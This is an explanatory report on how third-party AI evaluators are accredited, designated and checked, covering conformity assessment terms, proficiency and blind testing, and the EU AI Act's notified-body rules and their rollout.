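# Accreditation and oversight of third-party AI evaluators: EU notified bodies, frontier audit proposals and safety institutes

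## What does it mean to check an evaluator?

A third-party evaluator of AI is an organisation, separate from both the developer and the customer, that tests or audits an AI system or the company behind it. The EU's AI Act requires an outside assessor, known as a notified body, for some high-risk AI systems. Several proposals would have private auditors examine the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test these models. These arrangements depend on evaluators doing good work, so someone needs a way to check that work. The vocabulary for discussing such checks originated with manufactured goods.

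Suppose a laboratory publishes a report on a new model. Its staff asked the model 400 questions about making dangerous pathogens, the model gave useful help on two of them, and the laboratory concludes that the model is safe in this respect. An official who reads the report cannot repeat the work, because she has no special access to the model, she is not a biologist, and the laboratory keeps its questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. But she can ask who owns the laboratory, whether anyone has watched it work, and whether it has ever examined a model whose dangers someone else already knew and, if so, whether it found them.

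### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

ISO and IEC, the two main publishers of international technical standards, define the basic terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020). Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets the requirements set for it.

The 400 questions are a *test*, because the laboratory followed a procedure to determine a characteristic of the model. A test produces a finding, here two in 400, but doesn't determine whether two is too many. *Inspection* includes that judgement: an inspector examines the object and decides whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. An expert who studied the model's safeguards and judged them adequate would be inspecting. In an *audit*, the auditor gathers information and evaluates it against requirements fixed beforehand. Audits commonly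 cover management systems and processes, so an auditor might check whether the developer followed its own safety policy. A developer with a dangerous model could pass such an audit by following a weak policy. *Certification* is the final step, in which a third party issues a statement that the object has met the requirements. ISO/IEC note that this statement carries no legal guarantee of its own.

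ISO/IEC define "third party" more strictly than ordinary speech does. The assessor must be independent of whoever provides the object and have no interest in using it. If a developer hires an outside consultant but controls the work, ISO/IEC still class the work as first-party. Independence here means freedom from another's control. Payment is treated separately, under impartiality, which means freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A laboratory can therefore be independent of a developer and still have a conflict of interest because it hopes for repeat business.

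### Accreditation, designation and licensing

*Accreditation* is an accreditation body's attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks, so a laboratory accredited to test drinking water is not thereby accredited to test AI models. Internationally, an accreditation body can draw its authority from government, contracts or acceptance in the market. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, explains that under EU law only a national accreditation body can accredit, and that it does so against harmonised standards (European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal) and any extra rules for the sector.

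PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, reproduces an older ISO/IEC definition of *designation* as "governmental authorization of a conformity assessment body to perform specified assessment activities". Accreditation is a judgement about competence, whereas designation allows an assessor to do work that the law reserves for designated bodies. In the UK, according to the government's *Guidelines on the appointment of UK conformity assessment bodies*, the Secretary of State appoints product assessors after an assessment of their competence, and the letter of appointment lists the products they may assess. Accreditation often comes before designation. IANZ, New Zealand's accreditation body, also designates assessors under several trade agreements and requires them to obtain accreditation first, according to its *Designated conformity assessment body*.

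*Licensing* is also an act of a public authority, and it permits someone to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A licence shows that its holder met the conditions for getting it. Licensing and designation are similar enough that a legislature could use either word for much the same arrangement. Knowing what the authority examined before it agreed is usually more informative than knowing which word applies. An official who learns that the pathogen laboratory holds a licence, a designation or an accreditation does not yet know whether anyone checked that the laboratory's findings were correct.

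### The chain of trust

Behind the developer stands the evaluator, and behind the evaluator an accreditation body. CEN and CENELEC describe the structure as five levels of requirements, with level 1 at the top of the chain and level 5 at the bottom. From the bottom up:

- Level 5 holds the requirements for the object itself, such as an AI system. The developer has to meet them.
- Level 4 holds rules for assessing a particular kind of product or sector, and the evaluator has to meet these.
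- Level 3 holds general rules for a type of assessment. CEN and CENELEC prefer one of these, the product certification standard ISO/IEC 17065, for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems.
- Level 2 covers the activities, such as testing or inspection, in which an evaluator must show competence to gain accreditation.
- Level 1 holds the requirements for accreditation bodies, in the standard ISO/IEC 17011.

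Accreditation bodies check whether their peers meet the level 1 requirements through peer evaluation. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, describes its own evaluations in *International recognition and the global accreditation network*. Every four years a multinational team of more than ten evaluators reviews its policies, procedures and services and spends at least a week on site. The last review ended successfully in November 2024, and the next is due in November 2028. Bodies that pass can join mutual recognition agreements, under which members accept each other's accreditations as equivalent. Global ACI now runs these agreements at the global level. Its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) announced that on 1 January 2026 the organisation replaced two older associations, ILAC for laboratories and inspection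 bodies and IAF for certification.

So the chain of checks ends with accreditation bodies that vouch for each other. It has to end somewhere, and peers at least know the work, but they also benefit from mutual recognition, which gives them some reason to find each other competent. It matters more to the official that nobody above the evaluator normally examines the model. The accreditation body examines the laboratory, and peer evaluators examine the accreditation body. Her confidence in the report should therefore depend on whether the accreditation body's checks would have exposed a laboratory that gets wrong answers.

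### Five checks on an evaluator

In an entry check, an authority examines an evaluator's staff, independence and written procedures before admitting it. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* divides the process into an application, a contract review, a pre-assessment or desktop assessment, and an initial assessment. The authority can find unqualified staff, missing procedures or an owner who also holds shares in the developer. Finding such a shareholding is important because an exam would not reveal it. But the check covers the organisation at only one moment, mostly before it has done the work it is being admitted to do.

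**2. Periodic review.** The authority repeats the entry check's questions at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw the evaluator's status if the answers have worsened. UKAS carries out surveillance, full reassessments and unannounced assessments. A review can reveal that the laboratory's only biologist has left, or that staff have stopped following the manual. It tends to miss whatever the entry check missed, since the questions are the same. In AI, a procedure that worked on last year's models may also fail on this year's, and a reviewer who compares the laboratory's conduct with its manual will find nothing wrong.

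**3. Witnessing and file review.** An assessor from the accreditation body accompanies the evaluator on a job or reviews finished files. *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2021), from the US accreditation body IAS, explains that in certification, accreditation bodies must have a sampling procedure for witnessing a representative number of jobs and staff. Witnessing and file review can expose skipped steps, or a conclusion that the recorded evidence does not support. But people may take more care while someone watches them, and a file holds only the evidence that the evaluator thought to collect.

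An evaluator can pass all of these checks and still call a dangerous model safe. Suppose the pathogen laboratory's procedure is to ask each question only once, but a determined user who rephrased the questions and kept trying would get useful help on 60 of the 400. The laboratory passes the entry check because its staff are well qualified and have no ties to the developer. Nothing has changed a year later, so it passes the review. The witness sees staff ask every question once, as the manual requires. The file reviewer recalculates the score of two out of 400 and also gets half of one per cent.

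The fault is in the procedure, and each checker judged the work against that procedure. An expert witness could notice the weakness and object, which does happen and is a good reason to send experts. But the two professionals would then disagree, with no known answer to settle the matter. The same problem occurs in physical measurement, where a laboratory can carefully weigh samples on a balance that always reads low. UKAS (2026), in a draft policy out for consultation, gives this kind of systematic error as a reason to add external quality measures to internal ones, because external measures are more likely to catch biases and faulty procedures that a laboratory may not see itself.

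**4. The declared proficiency test.** An organiser sends the evaluator items to examine and scores the results against criteria set in advance. The evaluator knows that it is taking a test. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the standard for organisers of such tests, defines a *proficiency test* as the use of an *interlaboratory comparison* to evaluate how well the participants perform. In an interlaboratory comparison, two or more laboratories measure or test the same or similar items under conditions fixed beforehand. Such comparisons can also serve other purposes, such as a collaborative trial of a new method, in which the organisers take the laboratories' competence for granted and study the method.

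A declared test could have revealed the pathogen laboratory's mistake if the organiser had sent the laboratory a model known to give dangerous help under persistent questioning. The reliability of such a test depends largely on the source of the correct answer. ISO/IEC allow an organiser to take it from a reference measurement, a group of experts or the consensus of all the participants. If every participant asks each question only once, their consensus will contain the same mistake. The safest test item is one whose answer the organiser knows independently, for example because it built the item.

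Accreditation can include this check. ILAC (2024) treats participation in proficiency tests or other interlaboratory comparisons as mandatory for testing laboratories where these are available, appropriate and deemed necessary. A laboratory does not automatically lose its accreditation after a poor result, but the accreditation body must look for evidence of prompt corrective action. Under UKAS's draft policy, applicants must show satisfactory results, or have dealt with the cause of unsatisfactory ones, before they gain accreditation. Where no suitable test exists, a laboratory may demonstrate the validity of its results by other means, such as repeating its own measurements. ISO/IEC warn that new fields may lack valid methods, suitable items or enough participants for a proficiency test. Frontier AI evaluation looks like such a field, so a laboratory that evaluates AI could plausibly hold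 accreditation without ever having taken a proficiency test. A cheaper substitute is to give two laboratories parts of the same sample and compare their results, which can reveal that at least one is wrong but can miss an error they share.

Participants can make a special effort on a declared test, which is its obvious weakness. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they would normally analyse a customer's sample once. Anecdotally, some laboratories also halt other work and recalibrate their instruments for the test. Easy items are another problem. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that a test must separate the best performers from the worst, which requires items of varied difficulty.

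Proficiency tests can easily miss rare errors. ANSI, the US standards institute, puts the reported frequency of laboratory errors at 0.012 to 0.6 per cent of all test results. If errors occur at random at the higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one in 100 test items is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. At the lower rate it is about 1 per cent. Proficiency tests are much better at finding systematic faults, because a laboratory whose method always misses a certain danger will fail on the first item that contains it.

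**5. The blind proficiency test.** The evaluator receives a test item disguised as ordinary work, so it has no reason to make a special effort. A blind test also covers parts of the job that a declared test leaves out. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that open tests differ from routine casework in their packaging, paperwork and distribution. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center submits mock cases to its own laboratories, in addition to the annual tests that accreditation requires, and describes this as a test of the entire quality management system. If the item comes through an apparently paying client, a blind test may also reveal an evaluator that is lenient with its customers, which a declared test is unlikely to do.

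A blind test shows that something went wrong but not always where, so someone still has to go through the file afterwards. It can only contain faults that the organiser has thought of and can build into an item. Above all, it is hard to arrange. ISO/IEC mention the problem of packaging and shipping an item so that it stays anonymous. A laboratory that handles thousands of blood samples will not notice one more, but an evaluator that examines five frontier models a year, each from a famous developer, would probably be suspicious of a sixth from an unfamiliar company.

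## When does the EU AI Act require an outside assessor, and what does the assessor do?

The EU's AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to have a conformity assessment before it goes on sale or into use. For most of the uses the Act lists, the company behind the system does the assessment itself. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems and some AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Article 43 sets out which systems need which kind of assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of that article in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's annotated text, shows the changes within the full Act.

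The Act calls the responsible company the *provider*, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. On every route, the system must meet the same kinds of requirement, which cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a *quality management system*, the procedures it uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its AI.

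### Self-assessment for most listed uses

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight groups. For seven of them, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body, under a procedure in Annex VI called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which shows buyers that the system meets EU requirements. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can do all of this with its own staff.

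The legislators explained in the Act's preamble (*Recital 125*) that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience in product safety and the risks here are different. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven groups, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Considering capacity is sensible, but it means that a shortage of assessors counts as a reason not to require them.

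### Biometric systems

The remaining group in Annex III, biometrics, covers systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or recognise their emotions. Providers of these systems may choose between self-assessment and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or *common specifications*, which are technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself if standards are late or inadequate.

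The provider must go to a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if it has not fully applied an existing standard, or if it has not applied existing common specifications. If the Commission has recognised a standard with a restriction, this duty covers only the restricted part.

The reasoning seems to be that a standard defines in advance what is good enough, whereas a company that uses its own method needs someone else to judge it. This is reasonable, but a provider that chooses self-assessment also decides whether it has applied the standard in full, and nobody outside the company checks this before the system is sold.

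A provider that needs a notified body can pick any of them. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note that scholars have criticised this reliance on private assessors with contracts with the companies they assess. (The four of them work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name.)

If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are to use the system, the provider cannot choose its notified body. The *market surveillance authority*, a public body that normally checks products already on the market, does the assessment instead. This removes the commercial relationship between provider and assessor, but the authority may later have to police a system it approved. The exception applies only where the provider follows the outside-assessment procedure, so as Article 43 is worded, a company that sells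 face recognition to the police and has applied the standards in full may still assess itself. For some systems under the AI Office, the Commission takes charge of outside assessments and delegates the work to notified bodies.

### What the notified body does

Annex VII describes the outside assessment. The provider applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. This stops providers from applying to several at once and choosing the most lenient decision. A provider that is refused could still apply to a second body, but the first must inform the other notified bodies of the refusal.

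The notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system. It reads the provider's description of its procedures, decides whether they satisfy Article 17, and gives reasons for its decision. If the provider later wants to change the procedures, the notified body decides whether its approval still holds or it needs to reassess them.

The technical documentation for the AI system comes next. In it, the provider has to describe its risk management, its validation and testing procedures and the measures it used for accuracy and robustness. The provider also has to include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It has to list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe in detail how it met the requirements.

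The notified body may need more than paperwork, and Osborne Clarke's text of Annex VII shows how its powers increase by stages:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant, but only as far as its task requires. Access can be remote.
- It may tell the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests.
- If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
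- It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is mostly audit and inspection. A notified body has to run its own tests only if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, so it may certify a system without ever running the system itself. An assessor that fails to notice a weak test has no duty to run a better one. If a provider asked its system each question only once, as the pathogen laboratory did, the assessor would have to recognise from the logs that once was not enough. Checking a notified body's performance would therefore include checking whether it can spot bad testing in a provider's file.

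If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. When the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Article 44 limits certificates to four years for the uses in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. After a reassessment, the notified body can extend a certificate by up to the same number of years, and can do so more than once.

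While the certificate is valid, the notified body carries out periodic audits to make sure that the provider keeps to its approved procedures. Annex VII sets no interval between audits. The provider must let the notified body into the premises where staff design, develop and test the system, and the body may test the system again during an audit. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. Providers can appeal these decisions.

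The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not trigger a new assessment.

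### A worked example

Suppose a company makes software that private stadium operators use to pick out banned supporters in a football crowd by comparing faces with a database. This is remote biometric identification, because it identifies people at a distance without their active involvement.

Suppose first that harmonised standards cover all the requirements and that the company has applied them in full. It can then either assess the system itself or go to a notified body, which it might do if stadium operators prefer a certificate. It chooses self-assessment. Its staff check the quality management system, the documentation and the development process. The company then signs the declaration, registers the system in an EU database and starts selling it.

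Now suppose the company's engineers disliked the standard's method for measuring false matches and used their own. Because the company has applied only part of the standard, it must go to a notified body. The company's signed test reports show one false match per 10,000 faces, but all the test images came from well-lit entrance gates, and customers will point their cameras at the stands on winter evenings. A good assessor would ask for tests in poor light, and would run its own if the company's new tests were still inadequate. A careless assessor would follow the same sequence of steps in Annex VII but issue a four-year certificate because a properly signed report showed a low error rate.

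The first scenario is not yet possible. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. One standard, EN 18286, has reached that stage. It covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists its entry into force as 14 October 2026. The other standards were still under development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its author keeps updated.

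A standard for a provider's procedures does little to help it avoid an outside assessor, because the choice of assessment route under Article 43 depends on standards for the requirements on the AI system itself. If no such standards are ready in time and the Commission adopts no common specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor.

### AI inside regulated products

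A second group of high-risk systems comes from the EU product laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system falls into this group if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. The provider then follows the product law's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. Since July 2026, the procedure has also included an assessment of the quality management system and Annex VII's rules on data and model access, testing and periodic audits. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

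This route does not always require a notified body either. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council kept that option, provided that the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. They added that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to choose an outside assessor.

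This seems contradictory, because the AI counts as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues resolve the contradiction by asking whether the product law would require an outside assessor if the manufacturer had applied no standards. The amended text fits that reading, because it expressly describes manufacturers who have high-risk AI in their products but may not need an outside assessor.

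The July amendment moved machinery out of this group and into Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law.

The main argument for using existing product procedures is that they avoid duplicate assessments. Without this arrangement, the maker of a lift with an AI door sensor might need one assessment for the lift and another for the sensor. Jacobs and colleagues recount that the Commission already aimed to prevent such duplication in the white papers that preceded the Act. In 2026 the legislators again cited cost, particularly for small companies and start-ups, and said the AI requirements complement product law by addressing risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Another possible argument is that an assessor who knows lifts is well placed to judge what happens when a door sensor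 fails.

Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators put this saving ahead of the risks. They object first to how the Act decides which systems are high-risk. If a product law requires no outside assessment, AI in the product isn't classed as high-risk, even if adding it made the product more dangerous. Product laws assign procedures according to the product's hazards, and legislators wrote most of these laws without AI in mind. The paper's starkest example is custom-made medical software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill the patient. This software belongs to the highest class of medical device, but the medical device law exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment unless they are implants in that class. The AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore don't apply to the software.

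The second objection is that the borrowed procedures check the wrong things. Under one common combination, a notified body examines the type of product, the manufacturer controls its own production, and nobody has to audit the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time examination is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour nobody can predict from its design. Such a system might, for instance, grow more biased through user feedback. An assessor would need to know how the company handles such changes, and can learn this only by watching over time.

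The July amendment addresses much of this second objection. The Commission had proposed adding a review of the quality management system while dropping the rules on examining the AI system's documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some assessors would then examine the organisation but not the AI. The adopted text requires both, which is a real improvement wherever a notified body takes part. The objection about classification still stands, because the amendment kept the link between high-risk status and the product law's own requirement for outside assessment. Their complaint about self-assessment under Annex VI also stands. That procedure involves a single review of the quality management system and no outside surveillance afterwards.

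They have fewer complaints about the assessors, and they think the accreditation standards for these procedures are generally well suited to ensuring technical and organisational competence. This judgement covers the requirements that assessors must meet, but they did not measure how well any assessor performs.

### When the rules start to apply

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

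They gave two main reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. According to the European Parliament's note, the Commission asked for standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. On the second reason, the Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendment (available on IPEX) also mentions delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. If the rules had started on time, some providers would have been legally required to use an assessor when few or none were available.

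Systems already on the market get even more time. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. The football company could put its software on sale in November 2027 and supply stadiums for years without a conformity assessment, although software companies tend to change their designs often. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

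## How does an organisation become a notified body, and how many are there?

To become a notified body, an organisation applies to an authority in its own EU member state. The authority checks it against the AI Act's requirements, designates it, and notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's note, more than two years before any high-risk system has to comply. That should have given assessors time to qualify, but most member states were late in setting up their authorities, and at the end of 2026 there were probably few or no notified bodies under the Act.

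### The authority and the application

Every member state must have at least one *notifying authority*, which assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. The European Commission's text of *Article 28* allows a state to leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. A notifying authority may not do the work of notified bodies or sell consultancy, since it would then compete with the firms it assesses. The officials who decide whether to notify an applicant must be different from those who assessed it. The authority also needs enough competent staff, with expertise in fields such as AI and law, but Article 28 doesn't specify how many.

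Suppose a Danish testing company wants to assess face recognition software like the football company's. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 29*, it must apply in the country where it is established, so it cannot choose the most lenient authority in Europe. A multinational, however, can choose which of its subsidiaries applies. The application describes the company's assessment activities, its procedures and the types of AI system it considers itself competent to assess. The company attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. If not, it has to give the authority all the documents needed to verify that it meets the requirements and to keep checking that it does.

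Accreditation is therefore optional, although Jacobs and colleagues describe it as the preferred way for notified bodies to show technical competence. It also saves the notifying authority work, which probably helps an authority that has only just hired its first AI specialist.

### Scope codes

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI system. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a list of codes to the Act, Annex XIV, which applicants must use to say what they want to assess. Eleven product codes correspond to the product laws in Section A of Annex I, so AIP 0104 stands for lifts and AIP 0111 for medical devices. Three biometric codes cover remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. A further eight codes describe the technology:

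| Code | Technology |
|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, and systems based on search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Machine learning systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
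| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

Authorities can combine a technology code with a product or biometric code. The Danish company would ask for AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) together with AIH 0204. It would have to refuse a toy maker's request to assess a talking doll built on a language model, because it would have neither the toy code nor the generative AI code.

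The legislators wanted the combinations to ensure that an assessor is fully competent for every system it takes on. The codes should help, since an authority has to ask about image recognition and toys separately. But conventional machine learning has five codes, divided mostly by type of data, while all generative AI shares one. An assessor that had only examined image generators could in principle hold the same code as one that specialised in medical chatbots. Agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) shares a code with other new kinds of AI. The Commission can add, withdraw or move codes as the technology changes, without a new law.

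### Independence and staff

The European Commission's text of *Article 31* sets the requirements for the applicant. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. A competitor might benefit from failing a good system or from studying its documentation. The body may still use systems it has assessed if it needs them for its own operations.

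A notified body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. Article 31 also bars them from any activity that could conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. Otherwise, a firm could advise a provider on how to fix its risk management and later assess work based on that advice.

It is harder to say where consultancy begins. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, offers testing of algorithms and datasets to confirm that AI systems perform as intended. Testing is ordinary work for an assessor. But if the tester also recommended a different training set, that would look much more like consultancy, and a notifying authority would have to decide whether the same company could still certify the system.

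Article 31 also omits a safeguard in Decision 768/2008, the EU's general template for product laws. The template forbids assessment bodies from tying the pay of managers and assessors to the number or results of assessments. An authority could perhaps derive this rule from the body's general duty to organise itself so as to protect its impartiality, and accreditation standards have their own rules on financial pressure. The omission is still strange, because the provider chooses its assessor.

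Article 31 requires notified bodies to have "the highest degree of professional integrity" and the competence needed in the specific field. They must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available, with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. There is no minimum number of staff or years of experience, so two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether a company with three machine learning engineers qualifies. If either authority approved the company, it could issue certificates for the whole EU market.

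A notified body's staff must also observe professional secrecy about everything they learn from an assessment, except towards the notifying authorities of the country where they work. Since the body may hold a provider's training data, it must have suitable cybersecurity. It needs liability insurance unless the state accepts liability or carries out the assessment itself. Its procedures must take account of the provider's size and the AI system's complexity. It must also keep up with the relevant standards and coordinate with other notified bodies.

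### Subcontractors

Article 33 allows a notified body to subcontract work if, for example, it lacks specialists in attacks on face recognition systems. It must make sure that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the notifying authority, and get the provider's agreement. The notified body remains fully responsible for the work. It must keep documents on the subcontractor's qualifications and work available to the authority for five years after the subcontract ends.

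Article 31 also requires the body to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the work outsiders do for it. This prevents a company with a good reputation but no engineers from outsourcing all the work. The article doesn't specify how much expertise is enough. Someone who can follow a report on attacks against face recognition may still not notice that the tester left out the most effective attack.

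These conditions are all checked when a body applies. Article 31 requires the body's structure and operation to create confidence in its performance and results, but it does not require the applicant to show that it can find known faults in a system.

### The standards behind an accreditation certificate

If the Danish company applies for accreditation first, the accreditation body needs a standard to judge it by. Jacobs and colleagues report that neither the EU nor the member states have set one for assessments under Annex VII. Accreditation bodies can use a non-binding list of preferred standards published by their association, European co-operation for Accreditation. The list gives authorities in different countries a common starting point.

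Like CEN and CENELEC, the association prefers the product certification standard ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII. Its reason is that Annex VII covers technical documentation as well as the quality management system. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certifier to evaluate the product against specified requirements and to leave the certification decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation. If the certifier does its own testing, the tests must meet the relevant requirements of the laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025.

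ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that audit and certify management systems. It requires a two-stage initial audit, which checks first whether the organisation is ready and then whether its system works in practice. It also requires surveillance audits at least once a year and recertification every three years. The association prefers this standard mainly for Module H, a procedure in some product laws in which the assessor approves the manufacturer's full quality assurance system. Because an auditor of procedures may know little about products such as boats or radios, the association adds that the auditors must be able to make professional judgements about the product.

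ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the most AI-specific of these standards. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI. It includes requirements for what auditors must know about AI and how long they should spend on an audit. Auditing under this standard is relevant experience for a future notified body, but accreditation under it would not by itself show that an assessor can judge the AI system itself.

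The preferred standard for Annex VII is a general one that can also be used by certifiers of other products, such as window frames, so the accreditation body has to work out for itself what an assessor of face recognition systems must know to be competent. The Commission could help, as its 2025 proposal, available on IPEX, lists future guidelines on the competences and designation of assessors.

### Notification and objections

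Once the notifying authority is satisfied, it informs the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool. *Article 30*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the notification to include full details of the assessment activities, procedures and types of AI system, and the attestation of competence. If the applicant has no accreditation, the authority must instead send documentary evidence of the applicant's competence.

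The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the applicant can begin work as a notified body. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the relevant member state and the applicant, then decides whether the authorisation is justified.

The objection period matters because every country has to accept the decisions of the least demanding authority, and a state may have an interest in growing its own testing industry. Two weeks is enough to notice a missing document or a code that the accreditation doesn't support, but it gives another government little time to judge the assessors' competence independently. For accredited applicants, the system therefore relies mostly on the accreditation body.

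Finally, the Commission gives the new notified body an identification number, unless it already has one under another law. *Article 35* also requires the Commission to publish a list of all notified bodies and the activities each may carry out. The Commission keeps such lists in NANDO, a public database.

### Existing assessors of regulated products

Many likely applicants are already notified bodies for lifts, medical devices or other products. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council made it easier for them to be designated under the AI Act as well. Where the product law provides for it, a body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and the resulting designation covers all of those products. The legislators said this should keep the same level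 of scrutiny.

The original Act let a notified body designated under product law assess the AI in the products it covers without a separate AI Act designation, with no time limit. The amended Article 43 keeps this power but requires the body to apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

A body has this power only if the authority that notified it under the product law has already checked its independence, its freedom from design work and consultancy, its competence, and its staff. Article 31's requirement on staff includes knowledge of the relevant types of AI. An authority that last examined a lift assessor in 2021 might have asked about cables, brakes and doors, but not whether the staff understood AI. Read literally, the condition would then exclude that assessor. A more lenient authority might accept that the assessor had enough competent staff in general, which would let more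 bodies start work but weaken the check.

The dates cause a second difficulty. According to the preamble, the interim power should last for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. The requirements for AI in regulated products start only on 2 August 2028. On that reading, the power would expire six months before anyone was obliged to have an assessment, and would help only manufacturers who wanted one early. But the article itself sets a deadline for applying and no end date for the power, so a body that applied on time could argue that it may continue while it waits for a decision. This reading seems more workable, but a manufacturer planning to launch in August 2028 would want certainty.

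### How many authorities and notified bodies exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that only nine of the 27 had appointed both by 17 June 2026. Twelve had appointed one or had announced or drafted plans, and six had appointed neither. Of the EU's five largest economies, only Italy had appointed both. Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands were still working on their laws.

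There are more notifying authorities than countries that are ready, because some countries have several. Slovenia has five, and Finland and Ireland have four each. The institute's entries for the nine countries add up to 19. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 28 on 1 September across the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The difference may be partly due to new appointments over the summer and partly to a looser count, since 12 of the database's 72 records do not rest on primary sources such as laws and decrees. A fair estimate for late 2026 is 20 to 30 notifying authorities, with several countries still lacking one.

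On 10 March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a large testing and certification company, announced that it was the first organisation accredited for biometric systems under the AI Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, which covers all three types of biometric system. Two weeks later BSI announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three types. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported that DEKRA was the first "officially authorized" organisation, and DEKRA's press release also used the word "authorized".

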